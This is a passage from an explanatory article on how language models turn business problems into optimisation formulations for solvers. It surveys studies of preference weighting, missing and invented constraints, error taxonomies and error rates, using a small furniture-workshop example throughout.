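| Step-by-step reasoning, then code | 17.8% | 51.1% | 73.3% |
| ORThought | 28.9% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| Chain-of-Experts | 37.8% | 68.9% | 77.8% |
| ASTOR | 26.7% | 73.3% | 80.0% |

With GPT-5, ASTOR beat the next best methods by two problems. With the weakest model, simply asking for code worked much better, perhaps because it couldn't follow a long grammar. The choice of language model again matters more than which of the better methods is used.

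The solver makes a large difference in both tables. Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability*, found the same with a different kind of solver, which minimises the total weight of the logical statements it has to break. In their example, GPT-5.5 had to schedule six jobs with preferred deadlines. Its own schedule put one job ahead of another that had to come first. When it wrote code for the solver instead, the solver found the best possible schedule, which missed only one deadline.

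### Can wording supply a weight?

"Strongly prefers" is stronger than "prefers", but the wording doesn't specify by how much. Goel and colleagues point out that the weights 3, 14, 86 and 1,592 would put the nurses' phrases in the same order as the original 1, 2, 3 and 100. A language model that assigned weights of 1, 5 and 10 to the three kinds of preference would also preserve their order. But those weights would favour granting one "prefers" request over three "slightly prefers" requests, while the original weights would favour granting the three.

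In a second test, Goel and colleagues supplied the original weights. The number of optimal rosters rose from 9 to 14 out of 15 for plain solver code, and from 8 to 12 for ASTOR. Every valid roster from the methods that used a solver was optimal, and the remaining failures were rosters that broke a hard rule or were never produced. Guessed weights therefore seem to be why some of the earlier valid rosters were not optimal.

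Those shortfalls were small enough that staff on a ward might not notice them. In the first test, ASTOR's suboptimal rosters were between 1 and 4 penalty points worse than the best, where one refused "slightly prefers" request counts as 1 point. But this is a forgiving case, because it is easy to infer from the text that understaffing matters far more than everything else. In the workshop's problem, guessing 15 instead of 25 changes the plan.

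### Errors in ranking

ASTOR got six LexiBench problems wrong. In five of them, it combined the preferences and the cost in one weighted sum, and its solutions missed preferences that could have been met at a higher cost. In one problem, the goal is to choose a laptop that meets as many of five equally important wishes as possible, with price used only to break ties. ASTOR added the price to the number of missed wishes, so each missed wish added one point to a total that already included a price in the hundreds. As a result, it chose a laptop that met three wishes, although another met four.

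This mistake is striking because, for LexiBench and TravelPlanner, Goel and colleagues stated in every method's prompt that improving a less important preference can't make up for worsening a more important one. The two benchmarks therefore don't test whether a language model would choose a ranking without that instruction. A manager's email won't contain it, so the error may be more common in practice.

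In the sixth problem, ASTOR misread "we would sooner run without X than without Y" and ranked X above Y. The two methods that wrote solver code directly often met the right preferences but failed to choose the cheapest of the equally good options. This mistake accounted for 5 of 8 wrong answers with plain code and 10 of 12 with step-by-step reasoning.

A formulation can also confuse preferences with hard constraints. On TravelPlanner, ASTOR turned 17 of 124 preferences into hard constraints, 11 of them without harm. It also turned 5 of 116 hard constraints into preferences, and none of these caused a failure.

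Turning a preference into a hard constraint does no harm if the best plan would satisfy it anyway, but otherwise it can be expensive. When each shelf earns 25 and each missing shelf incurs a penalty of 25, requiring at least 12 shelves reduces the workshop's earnings from 1,150 to 1,080, a loss of 70 to avoid penalties of only 50. A hard constraint can also rule out every plan, as this one does when there are only 20 boards, though that failure is at least visible.

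Softening a rule may be worse, because the solver may break it without warning. Suppose desks earn 90 each and the showroom minimum of 5 shelves has become a preference. With a penalty of 25 per missing shelf, the solver still returns 17 desks and 6 shelves. With a penalty of 8, it returns 18 desks and 4 shelves, one below the minimum. The five softened rules in TravelPlanner caused no failures, but five cases are too few to show that softening a rule by mistake is safe, especially when the rule is a legal requirement such as a rest period.

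A correct ranking can still produce a strange plan. In one LexiBench problem, an organisation divides 29 days of work among four kinds of habitat restoration. Its top priority is to spend at least 21 days on erosion control and wetland repair combined. It would also like to use all 29 days and to give at least 10 days each to planting and trails. The plan from ASTOR's formulation gave 26 days to wetland repair and one to each of the other three.

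The benchmark counts this as correct because ASTOR's rankings and the answer key treat each wish as either met or missed. The top wish leaves at most eight days for planting and trails, so neither can reach 10 days, and spending one day on either counts the same as spending eight. Most organisations would probably rather split those days between the two. For the workshop with 20 boards, the same method would choose five desks and five shelves, because 10 shelves would miss the customer's target just as five would.

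### Asking people for the numbers

A language model can estimate how much a person values each option, or another method can infer this from the person's choices. *LAPPI* (Kuroki, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2025) takes the first approach to planning day trips. GPT-4 suggests sights based on the user's description of what they like, scores each from 0 to 10 and estimates how long a visit would take. A solver then finds the route that fits the available time and has the highest total score, after a small deduction for time spent. The user can change the request and try again.

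Adding up the scores sets trade-offs that the user never approved. Two sights that score 5 count as much as one that scores 10, so the solver might replace the museum the user came to see with two city squares.

Twelve people each planned three trips to cities they had never visited, two with versions of LAPPI and one with Google Maps, web search and ChatGPT. They found LAPPI easier and more efficient, and they were more confident in its plans. All the LAPPI plans kept within the time limit, while 4 of the 12 plans made with the other tools exceeded it. But there was no significant difference in whether people thought the finished plan reflected their preferences. A study this small could easily miss a real difference, but it gives no evidence that LAPPI's scores captured what people wanted better than they could themselves. The extra confidence may have come from having a tidy route.

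Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, instead worked out the weights from people's choices. They wanted to know how a system for allocating donor hearts should balance six goals, including years of life gained, survival on the waiting list and fair access. They assumed a linear utility, in which the value of an outcome x is

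u(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w₆x₆

with weights that are not negative and add up to 1. Nobody had to state a weight. Participants saw two possible outcomes for the whole system, with figures such as deaths and transplants per year, and chose one or said that they were too close to call.

If someone prefers outcome A to outcome B, the algorithm rules out any weights that give B a clearly higher value. It chooses comparisons that quickly shrink the range of remaining weights, then switches to a slower method that is certain to finish. The 26 participants needed between 17 and 74 comparisons, with an average of about 40.

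All participants then answered ten more questions, and their estimated weights predicted 75.8% of the answers exactly. Thirteen participants had also explained their choices in words, so Zilberstein and colleagues tested whether a language model could use those explanations to predict their answers better than the weights did.

| Method | Correct predictions for the 13 participants |
|---|---|
| Linear utility | 82.3% |
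| Language model with choices and explanations | 64.6% to 73.1% |
| Language model that also sees the estimated weights | 72.3% to 79.2% |
| Linear utility for clear cases, language model for close ones | 74.6% to 77.7% |

The ranges cover three language models. The best of them came within four answers out of 130 of the linear utility, a simple formula fitted to people's choices, so the study doesn't show that the formula is clearly better. But the language models, which read people's explanations, did no better than the formula, even when they could see its weights.

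The average weights were 0.37 for years of life gained and 0.28 for survival on the waiting list, and the other four goals made up the rest. Participants disagreed a lot. For example, the weight for patients who are hard to match for biological reasons averaged 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.16. The participants also came from academic communities, and patients and surgeons might choose differently, so using these averages means deciding whose priorities count.

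The workshop needs only one weight, so a few questions would do. The manager could choose between 15 desks and 10 shelves for 1,300 and 13 desks and 12 shelves for 1,260. If he chooses the second, avoiding a missing shelf is worth at least 20 to him. If he would still choose it at a cost of 30 per shelf but not at 40, the penalty should be between 30 and 40. At the new price, each further shelf costs 35. The penalty could be above or below that, so he needs one more question.

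### Choosing between weights, a ranking and several plans

According to Gurobi's *Multiple Objectives*, its solver can combine goals with weights, optimise them in order of priority, or do both. Weights are usually easier for the solver. According to a reply to a user's question in *Most efficient way to solve multiple objectives*, a ranking is often better suited but gets harder to solve with each goal, because every completed stage adds a constraint. Suitable weights, however, can be hard to find.

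A ranking is right when the business would never trade any of the higher priority for a gain in the lower one, for example patient safety for savings on overtime. People often say something comes first without meaning this. A manager who says the regular customer comes first may change his mind if two shelves would cost him 500. It helps to ask about an extreme case like this before ranking anything.

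Weights are better when there is a real rate of exchange, such as a contract that charges 25 for each late item. The formulation should record each number's unit and source, as in "25 per missing shelf, from the customer's contract", rather than just 25. A guessed weight needs checking again whenever prices change.

If nobody can say how much of one goal they would give up for more of another, the language model can have the solver find several plans to choose from. For the workshop, the solver would maximise earnings three times, with a minimum of 10 shelves, then 11, then 12.

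| Desks | Shelves | Missing | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | 2 | 1,300 |
| 14 | 11 | 1 | 1,280 |
| 13 | 12 | 0 | 1,260 |

This finds the compromise with 11 shelves, which a penalty per missing shelf would almost always skip. The manager can also decide without knowing what a penalty weight is. With six goals there would be far too many plans to list, so pairs of outcomes like those in the heart study are more practical. But many business problems have only one or two real conflicts, and three or four plans are often enough to settle them.

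## Kinds of formulation error, and the constraints dropped or invented

Turning a preference into a hard constraint is one of 83 types of error in Li and colleagues' classification for OptArgus, their auditing system. Operations research experts built the classification by analysing errors by hand and refining the list. Its four families are errors in the objective, variables, constraints and implementation. The first three make the written model differ from the description, while implementation errors make the solver code differ from the written model.

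| Family | Types | Example from the workshop | Resulting plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 18 | Desks earn 40 and shelves 60, instead of the other way round | 0 desks, 25 shelves |
| Variable | 18 | Desks and shelves can be fractions | 15 desks, 10 shelves |
| Constraint | 31 | The limit of 50 boards is missing | 0 desks, 40 shelves |
| Implementation | 16 | The written model has s ≥ 5, but the code has `s >= 0` | 15 desks, 10 shelves |

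The variable and implementation errors leave the correct plan unchanged, so nobody would find them by looking at it.

### Errors in the objective and variables

The crudest objective error is optimising in the wrong direction. If a power company wants the cheapest supply but the formulation maximises purchasing costs, the solver selects the most expensive generators first. People would probably notice that quickly. A wrong objective that resembles the right one is harder to notice. A firm that delivers chilled food might want to make its longest route as short as possible to keep the food cold. A formulation that minimises the total distance of all routes can save fuel but still include one route long enough for the food to get warm.

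The objective can also have the right goal but the wrong terms. If a staffing model includes wages and hiring costs but omits the cost of layoffs, the company may end up firing and rehiring the same people every few months. A delivery model with an invented fee for each route will send the goods along only a few routes. If an online shop's penalty for running out of stock has the wrong sign, the solver counts every shortage as a saving.

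Other errors concern units or the way costs rise with quantity. A data centre pays for electricity by the kilowatt-hour, so its cost is price times power times hours. If it plans in half-hour periods and the formulation leaves out the hours, the calculated bill is twice the true one. Costs can also rise in steps. If a lorry costs 500 and carries up to 20 tonnes, a load of 21 tonnes needs two lorries and costs 1,000, but a formulation that uses an average of 25 per tonne gives 525.

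A formulation can use variables that represent the wrong thing. Vans follow routes, so a routing formulation needs a yes-or-no variable for each van and each stretch of road. If it only has variables for the quantity of goods on each road, the solver can send parts of one van's load down different roads. Variables can also be too coarse or missing. A factory formulation with a variable only for total output can't keep each production line within its capacity, and an airline formulation with variables for captains but none for first officers leaves the first officers out of the roster.

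Sometimes the variables are correct individually, but the formulation lacks a constraint linking them. For example, it may have two sets of variables for the same van routes, with some constraints on one set and some on the other. Unless another constraint keeps the two sets equal, the solver can satisfy all the constraints by giving one van two different routes.

Some error types in the variable family don't make a formulation wrong. If a factory has two identical machines, every schedule has an equivalent with the machines swapped, and the solver may waste a lot of time examining both. Li and colleagues include this as an error because it can make large problems very slow to solve, so a count of variable errors under their scheme can be higher than the number of formulations that encode the wrong problem.

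### Errors in the constraints and the code

The constraint family has nine groups.

| Group | Types | Business case |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong meaning | 4 | A repair must run without a break, but the formulation only fixes the total number of repair days |
| Missing basic structure | 4 | The cheapest warehouse has no capacity limit, so it supplies everyone |
| Missing unstated rules | 3 | A nurse finishes a night shift and starts a morning shift with no rest |
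| False equivalents | 3 | Each customer has one road in and one road out, but the van's route falls into separate loops |
| Faulty logic | 4 | Staff can work extra hours only when overtime is switched off |
| Wrong totals or subscripts | 4 | Total deliveries equal total demand, but one customer gets double and another gets nothing |
| Wrong direction or limit | 4 | A production line's maximum output becomes its minimum |
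| Wrong strength | 3 | Customers may receive goods from several warehouses, but the formulation allows only one |
| Scheduling errors | 2 | Painting must wait for the length of the painting job, when it should wait for the length of the assembly job |

The loops come from using conditions that are necessary but not sufficient. A round trip needs one road into each customer and one road out, but two separate loops also meet that condition, and a van can't jump from one to the other. The formulation needs another constraint to rule out separate loops.

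Implementation errors affect only the solver code. A program may leave out a constraint, apply it to only some warehouses, or give a variable the wrong range. The last group of implementation errors occurs after the solver has finished. Even if the solver finds the right plan, the program can print the wrong variable or an old result, and the manager will then carry out the wrong plan.

The same error can fit several types. Suppose every customer must have exactly one service centre, but the formulation allows at most one. An expert could call this a misread quantity, an equality replaced by an inequality, or a constraint that is too weak, and the classification has a separate type for each. Dropped constraints are also spread across families. Seven types cover constraints missing from the written model, but a missing link between variables belongs to the variable family. A hard constraint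 turned into a penalty belongs to the objective family, and a constraint missing only from the code belongs to implementation.

### Two silent errors in the workshop

Allowing fractions and dropping the showroom minimum are both silent errors in the workshop's formulation. Neither changes the plan when a shelf earns 40, but both change it when a shelf earns 25.

| Formulation | Shelf earns 40 | Shelf earns 25 |
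|---|---|---|
| Correct | 15 desks, 10 shelves, 1,300 | 17 desks, 6 shelves, 1,170 |
| Fractions allowed | 15 desks, 10 shelves, 1,300 | 17.5 desks, 5 shelves, 1,175 |
| Showroom minimum dropped | 15 desks, 10 shelves, 1,300 | 20 desks, 0 shelves, 1,200 |

The change happens when a shelf earns 30, because two shelves take the same four hours as one desk and are then worth the same. Above 30, shelves are the better use of time, so the best plan includes at least 10 of them and the showroom minimum makes no difference. Below 30, desks are, so the workshop should make only as many shelves as the showroom minimum requires. Without that minimum, the solver's plan includes no shelves.

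The correct plan has six shelves, although the showroom needs only five. Five shelves would leave 70 hours, enough for 17.5 desks. Since the workshop can't sell half a desk, it makes 17 and uses the two remaining hours for a sixth shelf.

Rounding the fractional plan doesn't give the correct one. Rounding up to 18 desks and 5 shelves would take 82 hours, two more than the workshop has. Rounding down to 17 desks and 5 shelves is feasible but earns 1,145, 25 less than the correct plan.

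A plan that includes half a desk looks odd, but the plan with 20 desks and no shelves looks sensible and appears to earn 30 more than the correct one. A manager who remembers the showroom would reject it, but in a plan with thousands of products, people may not notice that one has fallen below its minimum.

The two errors can also hide each other. A formulation with both returns 20 desks and no shelves, and because these happen to be whole numbers, the answer doesn't reveal that the formulation allows fractions. Restoring the showroom minimum changes the answer to 17.5 desks and 5 shelves, and the repair may then appear to have caused the half desk.

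Asking a language model to reflect on its errors doesn't help much when the program runs but returns a wrong value. In a test on IndustryOR, *SemOPT* had a model do this for three rounds. It corrected only 21.4% of these errors, compared with 66.7% of those that stopped the program or left it without a feasible plan.

### Which part of the formulation fails most often

Constraints cause the most errors in most studies, although the studies count different things.

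| Study | What it examined | Most frequent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 6,292 formulations from 13 language models | Variables |
| *ORThought* | Failures of GPT-4.1-nano under three methods | Constraints |
| *SemOPT* | 40 wrong answers left after its own corrections | Constraints |
| *FrontierOR* | Faulty programs from 12 language models | Constraints and output format |

Li and colleagues gave 484 problems to each of 13 models, and experts labelled the results by family of error. They found variable errors in 1,126 formulations, implementation errors in 675, constraint errors in 571 and objective errors in 92. A formulation could have errors in several families.

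Variable errors can be the most common type here and constraint errors the most common elsewhere without either result being wrong. The difference may arise because Li and colleagues looked for errors in every formulation, including those with the right optimal value. They count a missing whole-number rule as a variable error even if the best plan has no fractions, whereas a study that examines only wrong answers would miss it. Error types that only slow the solver down may also add to the count of variable errors.

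*ORThought* instead classes an error as "incorrect" if the language model included a needed element but wrote it wrongly, "missing" if the model left the element out, and "spurious" if the element shouldn't be there. In every part of GPT-4.1-nano's formulations, incorrect elements outnumbered both missing and spurious ones. So when the model gets a constraint wrong, it has usually included a version of the required constraint but misstated it.

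ORThought prompts the model to identify the objective, variables and constraints before writing any mathematics. With this prompt, GPT-4.1-nano made fewer errors in variables and objectives than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning or repeated reflection, but the number of missing elements hardly changed. The extra structure seems to have helped the model express the elements it had identified, but not to identify more of them. GPT-4.1-nano is small and fairly old, so current models may omit fewer elements.

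Crashes can hide formulation errors. *ORThought* found 31 problems where the code failed to run, and its repair step got 25 of them running. Only 11 of the 25 gave the correct optimal value. The other 14 had a further mistake, which may have been there from the start or come from the repair.

The remaining errors in *SemOPT* come from three of the harder benchmarks. SemOPT couldn't correct them even after searching for better formulations.

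| Where the error arose | Errors |
|---|---|
| Modelling strategy | 9 |
| Written model: constraints | 15 |
| Written model: variables | 7 |
| Written model: objective | 4 |
| Written model: parameters | 2 |
| Solver code | 3 |

Constraints account for 15 of the 40 errors, but whether they are the largest group depends on how the errors are categorised. In SemOPT, the modelling strategy includes the choice of decision variables as well as the general type of problem. If all nine strategy errors were about variables, there would be 16 variable errors, one more than for constraints. The small number of code errors is clearer evidence that most errors at this stage are in the mathematics.

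*FrontierOR* covers much larger problems and stronger language models. Its tasks also require a fast solution method, so a program can fail for reasons unrelated to the formulation. Language-model agents identified the main cause of each faulty program's failure, along with any secondary causes they could support. They followed instructions that an expert had corrected after reviewing 50 cases.

| Language model | Largest kind of error | Share of that model's error labels |
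|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20, Qwen3-Coder-Plus, LLaMA-4-Maverick | Constraints | 34.8% to 45.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Constraints | 39.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Implementation | 34.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Implementation | 32.0% |

These percentages are shares of the errors, not error rates. Claude Opus 4.6 has about the same share of constraint errors as the three models in the first row, but it returned feasible plans far more often. There is only weak evidence that constraint errors make up a smaller share as models improve. Claude Fable 5, the best model in the test, fits that trend, but Claude Opus 4.6, which came second, doesn't.

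### Constraints that go missing or become too weak

In *FrontierOR*, the constraints that language models typically omit include capacity limits and the conservation rules that connect one period or place with the next. A language model can write sensible constraints for each warehouse or week and still leave out the ones that link the warehouses or weeks together.

Constraints that link one period to the next are particularly easy to omit at the beginning and end of a schedule. One *FrontierOR* task is to schedule power stations that are all off at the start. A generator can only increase its output at a limited rate, so the program has to compare each period's output with the previous period's. Qwen3.8-Max wrote this rule for every period except the first, which has no earlier period in the schedule, and its plan started with an output of 166.88 units where the limit was 140. Claude Fable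 5 handled this by adding a separate rule for the first period.

A formulation can also omit the linking constraints between a variable and the quantity it is supposed to measure. Suppose a factory wants to finish all its jobs as early as possible. The usual formulation minimises a variable z and requires z to be at least the finishing time of every job. Li and colleagues describe formulations that introduce z but leave out those constraints. The solver then sets z to zero, which is an impossible finishing time.

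In a *FrontierOR* task with uncertain losses, DeepSeek-R1 similarly let the solver avoid a required penalty for the possible damage to each item. It added a variable that could absorb the damage without being penalised, so the penalty had no effect. The program reported an objective value of about −9,274, while a correct calculation for the same decisions gave −8,386. Every line about the penalty was still there, so the mistake would be hard to find by checking the formulation against a list of rules.

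Language models also often weaken "exactly" to "at most". If a factory machine must be in exactly one operating mode at any time, "at most one" lets the solver choose no mode. How much this matters depends on the objective. The model for the investor who had to invest exactly 200,000 yuan still gave the right value, because the best plan spent all the money. But if a company is minimising the cost of serving customers, "at most one service centre per customer" lets the solver cut costs by serving nobody.

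The opposite mistake, changing "exactly one" to "at least one", also weakens the constraint. A flight needs one captain, but the formulation would allow two. If captains cost money, the solver is unlikely to assign a second. If the objective rewards keeping staff busy, it may assign a second captain to every flight. The same error can therefore be harmless in one company's formulation and serious in another's, depending on the objective.

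Limits on totals cause problems too. The workshop's 50 boards are for desks and shelves together. If a language model writes a separate limit of 50 for each product, the formulation becomes:

```
maximise     60d + 40s
subject to   4d + 2s ≤ 80     (hours)
             2d ≤ 50          (boards for desks)
             2s ≤ 50          (boards for shelves)
             s ≥ 5            (showroom)
             d ≥ 0
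             d and s whole numbers
```

The constraints look plausible because the number 50 appears in the right units beside the right material. But the solver plans 8 desks and 24 shelves, worth 1,440, which takes 64 boards. Li and colleagues give a similar example from a call centre, where a limit on each employee's hours per day becomes a limit on their hours in each period of the day. An employee with an eight-hour limit could then work far more than eight hours in a day.

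The error also happens in the other direction, when the formulation requires total deliveries to equal total demand instead of requiring each customer's demand to be met. If two shops want 50 crates each, sending all 100 to the nearer shop satisfies the total. This plan is likely to be cheaper than the correct one, so the solver will return it unless another constraint rules it out.

### Constraints that nobody asked for

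An invented constraint is harder to notice in a plan than a dropped one. If the formulation also contains all the real rules, the plan still meets them and the company can carry it out. But adding a constraint can never improve the optimal value, and if it excludes a better plan, the company earns less or pays more than necessary and nobody sees the alternative. The main exception is a constraint so strict that no feasible plan remains, which the solver reports.

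Changing "at least" to "exactly" is one way to invent a rule. The showroom needs at least 5 shelves, but a formulation with s = 5 stops the workshop from making any more. At the original earnings, the best plan is then 17 desks and 5 shelves, worth 1,220. This plan meets the showroom's requirement and uses 78 hours and 44 boards, so a manager looking at it would have no obvious reason to complain, even though the workshop loses 80 in earnings.

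Splitting a shared limit can have a similar effect. If the formulation reserves 25 boards for desks and 25 for shelves, the workshop makes 12 of each and earns 1,200. Nothing in the brief supports this division. Misreading a total can therefore add a rule that makes the constraint too strong, as here, or drop one and make it too weak, as when each product was given all 50 boards.

Language models also make up limits on single variables. Li and colleagues give the example of a weekly working-time variable with an upper limit of 8, when the real limit is 40 hours. The mistake may be easy to miss because 8 is a familiar number of daily working hours. A language model can also add a limit by accident if it sets M too small in x ≤ M × y, the rule for yes-or-no decisions. If it sets M to 10 for the workshop's shelves, it has invented a maximum of 10 shelves. This would make no difference at the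 original earnings, but if an order came in for 12 shelves, the solver would report that the workshop couldn't meet it.

A formulation can also include whole categories that are missing from the description. In another example from Li and colleagues, the description lists ten customers and the distances between them. The formulation puts customers 1 to 5 in region A and 6 to 10 in region B, then makes decisions by region, perhaps because the model was trained on many delivery problems with regions. Neighbouring customers may end up in different regions and get separate deliveries for no reason.

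A rule that is usually right can be wrong for a particular business. *SemOPT* examines an IndustryOR problem in which a company may deliver late, so unmet demand carries over to the next period. The first formulation used the standard stock equation and assumed that stock could not be negative. That is true of physical goods, but it left no way to represent orders still waiting for delivery, so in effect it added an invented constraint that every order had to be on time. The better formulation added a variable for the backlog.

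Two correct-looking constraints can also combine into an unintended rule. In a production and delivery task in *FrontierOR*, Claude Opus 4.6 numbered the customers in the order of each route, a standard way of preventing separate loops. But its formulation used the same variable for a road in both directions. If a vehicle used the road between two customers, one constraint required the first customer to come before the second, and another required the reverse. They couldn't both hold, so no vehicle could drive directly from one customer to another. The plan was feasible but cost 2,481, compared with 1,396 for the reference plan. The constraints would have worked with a separate variable for each direction.

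The same applies to invented costs. If the made-up fee for each delivery route is high enough, the solver will avoid opening new routes almost as if a constraint limited them.

### How many of the errors concern rules in the text

None of these four studies reports what share of constraint errors involves rules stated in the description rather than unstated ones. The benchmarks' design makes errors involving stated rules much easier to observe. For *FrontierOR*, 15 researchers checked that the description covered in plain words every element of the mathematical model except common-sense properties. Nearly all the constraint errors in that study should therefore involve rules that the language model could have found in the text or worked out from it.

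*ORThought* also removed 17 of the 100 problems in IndustryOR and 5 of the 269 in its version of NLP4LP because their descriptions lacked information needed for the formulation. This is reasonable for a benchmark, since a problem with several possible answers is hard to mark, but real business descriptions resemble the removed problems more than the remaining ones.

*SemOPT* attributes the large number of constraint errors to implicit requirements, and the late deliveries are an example. But it doesn't classify its 15 constraint errors by whether the problem description stated the rule, and 15 cases would be too few for a reliable percentage.

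Rules in the text can still get lost after the language model has interpreted them correctly. *FrontierOR* gave five strong models the correct mathematical formulation as well as the description for 50 tasks. The average share of feasible results fell from 48.7% to 46.4%, although it should have risen a lot if most infeasible plans came from misreading the description. Claude Fable 5 improved, while GPT-5.3-Codex did considerably worse. Part of the difficulty was that the models had to design fast programs for very large problems, and a program that ran out of time also counted as a failure. But the result suggests that a complete description, or even a complete written model, doesn't guarantee that every constraint reaches the final plan.

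The best evidence on unstated rules comes from the interview experiments, where language models silently filled in about a quarter to two fifths of the facts that researchers had hidden. Those figures are shares of gaps in descriptions, whereas the *FrontierOR* percentages are shares of errors in programs, so combining them would not show which kind of rule gets lost more often.

There is even less evidence on invented constraints. *ORThought* has a category for spurious elements, but many methods check mainly for missing or incorrect ones. None of the 31 constraint types of Li and colleagues is only for constraints with no basis in the problem. The closest, "constraint too strong", also covers real rules in an overly strict form. *SemOPT* damaged correct programs in ten ways to train its error detector. Four of these removed something, such as a constraint or a whole-number rule, and none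 added a new constraint.

Feasibility checks also catch dropped constraints more readily than invented ones. The checking programs in *FrontierOR* test whether a plan meets all the real constraints, so they can show which constraint a generated program has broken. A plan from a formulation with an invented constraint passes this test but has a worse objective value, which could equally come from a weak search for good plans. Someone has to read the generated program to find the reason.

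People may disagree about whether a constraint is invented. In one problem that *SemOPT* discusses, the reference formulation only required the number of trucks to be non-negative, while SemOPT's formulation also required it to be a whole number. A program that compared the two formulations marked this as a mismatch, but human reviewers accepted the whole-number constraint because a company can't send half a truck.

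## How often the formulations are wrong

The error rate depends on the problem, the language model and what counts as an error. Li and colleagues made the most careful count for short word problems. Their experts read all 6,292 formulations that 13 language models wrote for the same 484 problems.

The share of results with at least one error ranged from 14.9% for Kimi-K2.5 to 86.6% for Qwen3-4b, a very small model. The median was 28.1%. Six experts had first checked that every description was unambiguous and every reference answer correct, so faulty questions can't explain the errors. Most of the problems were easy. Nearly half (229) came from Mamo-Easy, a set of high-school-level problems, and only 10 came from IndustryOR.

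| Language model | Value matches | Fully correct | Wrong among matches | Most common errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 88.6% | 85.1% | 4.0% | Variables |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.5% | 81.2% | 5.1% | Variables |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 84.5% | 79.8% | 5.6% | Variables |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 80.2% | 79.3% | 1.0% | Variables |
| GLM-4.5-air | 82.2% | 77.9% | 5.3% | Variables |
| Qwen3-8b | 77.5% | 72.1% | 6.9% | Implementation |
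| SIRL (specialised) | 90.3% | 71.9% | 20.4% | Constraints |
| OptMATH (specialised) | 83.1% | 71.1% | 14.4% | Constraints |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81.4% | 67.8% | 16.8% | Variables |
| LLMOPT (specialised) | 76.2% | 65.9% | 13.6% | Variables |
| Qwen3-32b | 70.9% | 53.5% | 24.5% | Variables |
| ORLM (specialised) | 73.1% | 50.4% | 31.1% | Constraints |
| Qwen3-4b | 15.7% | 13.4% | 14.5% | Implementation |

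Qwen3-4b made 397 of the 675 implementation errors, so the totals make these errors look more common than they are for most models. The other 12 models have variable errors in 1,032 results, constraint errors in 531, implementation errors in 278 and objective errors in 79.

Qwen3-32b did much worse than the smaller Qwen3-8b, mainly because 39.3% of its results had variable errors. A single recurring mistake, such as not requiring variables to be whole numbers, could produce that rate, but the data can't confirm this because the experts labelled these results only by broad type of error.

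### Right values from wrong formulations

SIRL matched the reference value more often than any other model in the panel, but it ranked seventh for fully correct results. Of its 437 matching answers, 89 came from faulty formulations.

Across the panel, 4,788 results matched the reference value, but 580 of these (12%) were faulty. The experts found 2,084 faulty results in total, so comparing values alone would have missed more than a quarter of them.

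SIRL's training may explain part of its gap, although Li and colleagues didn't test this. A reward based on the solver's result does little to train the model to include constraints that aren't binding. But the reward can't be the whole explanation, because ORLM was trained on worked solutions and has an even larger gap. Constraint errors appear in 15.7% to 33.7% of results from SIRL, OptMATH and ORLM, while no general-purpose model exceeds 8.3%. The specialised models' small size and older base models may also contribute.

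The panel provides little evidence about the strongest models. Li and colleagues left out GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro because these problems were too easy for them to produce enough errors to study. They expect such models to make structural errors on harder problems, but having experts label those would cost much more. As a result, tests of the strongest models usually check only the optimal value.

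### Stronger models on harder problems

*Models Can Model, But Can't Bind* (Gao, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tests Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 on Text2Opt-Bench, a benchmark covering 12 kinds of problem, some with more than a thousand variables. For each problem, a program generates the business data and a solver finds the best value. GPT-5 then writes the description, either putting all the numbers in the prose or leaving gaps that a program fills with data tables. An answer is correct if its value is within 0.01% of the solver's.

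The table shows the share of wrong answers from a single attempt.

| Problem | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource allocation, numbers in prose | 10.1% | 15.3% | 12.1% |
| Average of the 11 kinds with data tables | 13.3% | 12.4% | 13.8% |
| Job-shop scheduling | 0% | 2% | 10% |
| Power transmission | 12% | 36% | 2% |
| Transport under uncertainty | 38% | 38% | 30% |
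| Delivery routes with time windows | 62% | 50% | 30% |

The averages are almost the same, but the results behind them differ widely. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 50 job-shop problems, which schedule jobs on machines, but failed on most of the delivery-route problems. A company that plans deliveries would learn very little from the average.

Newer models would probably do better on these problems. The research problems in *FrontierOR* are even harder. Five strong models failed to return a feasible result on them about half the time, partly because some of their programs were too slow.

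### More data, more mistakes

Gao and colleagues divide the task into two skills, modelling, which means choosing the right variables, constraints and objective, and binding, which means putting every number in the right place. This sense of "binding" is different from the one in "binding constraint".

The second skill was tested by increasing the amount of data in three kinds of problem without changing the structure of the formulation. The small versions had at most 10,000 tokens of data (a token is a short piece of text, such as part of a word or number), and the large ones had between 23,000 and 35,000. GPT-5's average error rate rose from 17% to 32%. For GPT-5-Nano, a smaller and cheaper model, it rose from 28% to 89%.

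The transport problems give the clearest evidence. GPT-5 and GPT-5-Nano both solved all 50 small ones, so both could write the formulation. On the large ones, GPT-5 got 10% wrong and GPT-5-Nano got 68% wrong.

The more numbers a problem description contains, the more likely a language model is to copy at least one wrongly. If it copies each number correctly with probability p, and the mistakes are independent, it copies all k numbers correctly with probability pᵏ. The workshop's description has nine numbers, so at 99.9% accuracy per number, the chance of copying them all correctly is about 99%. A company that ships goods from 25 warehouses to 25 shops has 625 transport costs, plus 50 figures for supply and demand. At the same accuracy, the chance of copying all 675 correctly is about 51%.

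The problem also occurs outside optimisation. Gao and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5 models to find several codes in a long text. Accuracy fell from above 90% to zero as the text grew from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens.

They then examined the failures on resource allocation, counting a failure as a copying mistake if the code had the correct number of variables and constraints but returned the wrong value. By this measure, copying mistakes made up 64% of Claude Opus 4.6's failures and 83% of GPT-5's. The two models' other failures were programs that didn't run. The measure probably overstates the share of copying mistakes, because turning "at least" into "at most", or letting a whole-number variable take fractions, doesn't change either count.

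In one problem with 12 variables and 13 constraints, GPT-5 wrote 12 of the constraints correctly, but in the other, about late deliveries, it included a coefficient that belonged to a safety constraint. The error changed the optimal value from 581.41 to 580.06, a difference of 0.2%, which is too small to notice by looking at the result.

### Keeping the numbers in a file

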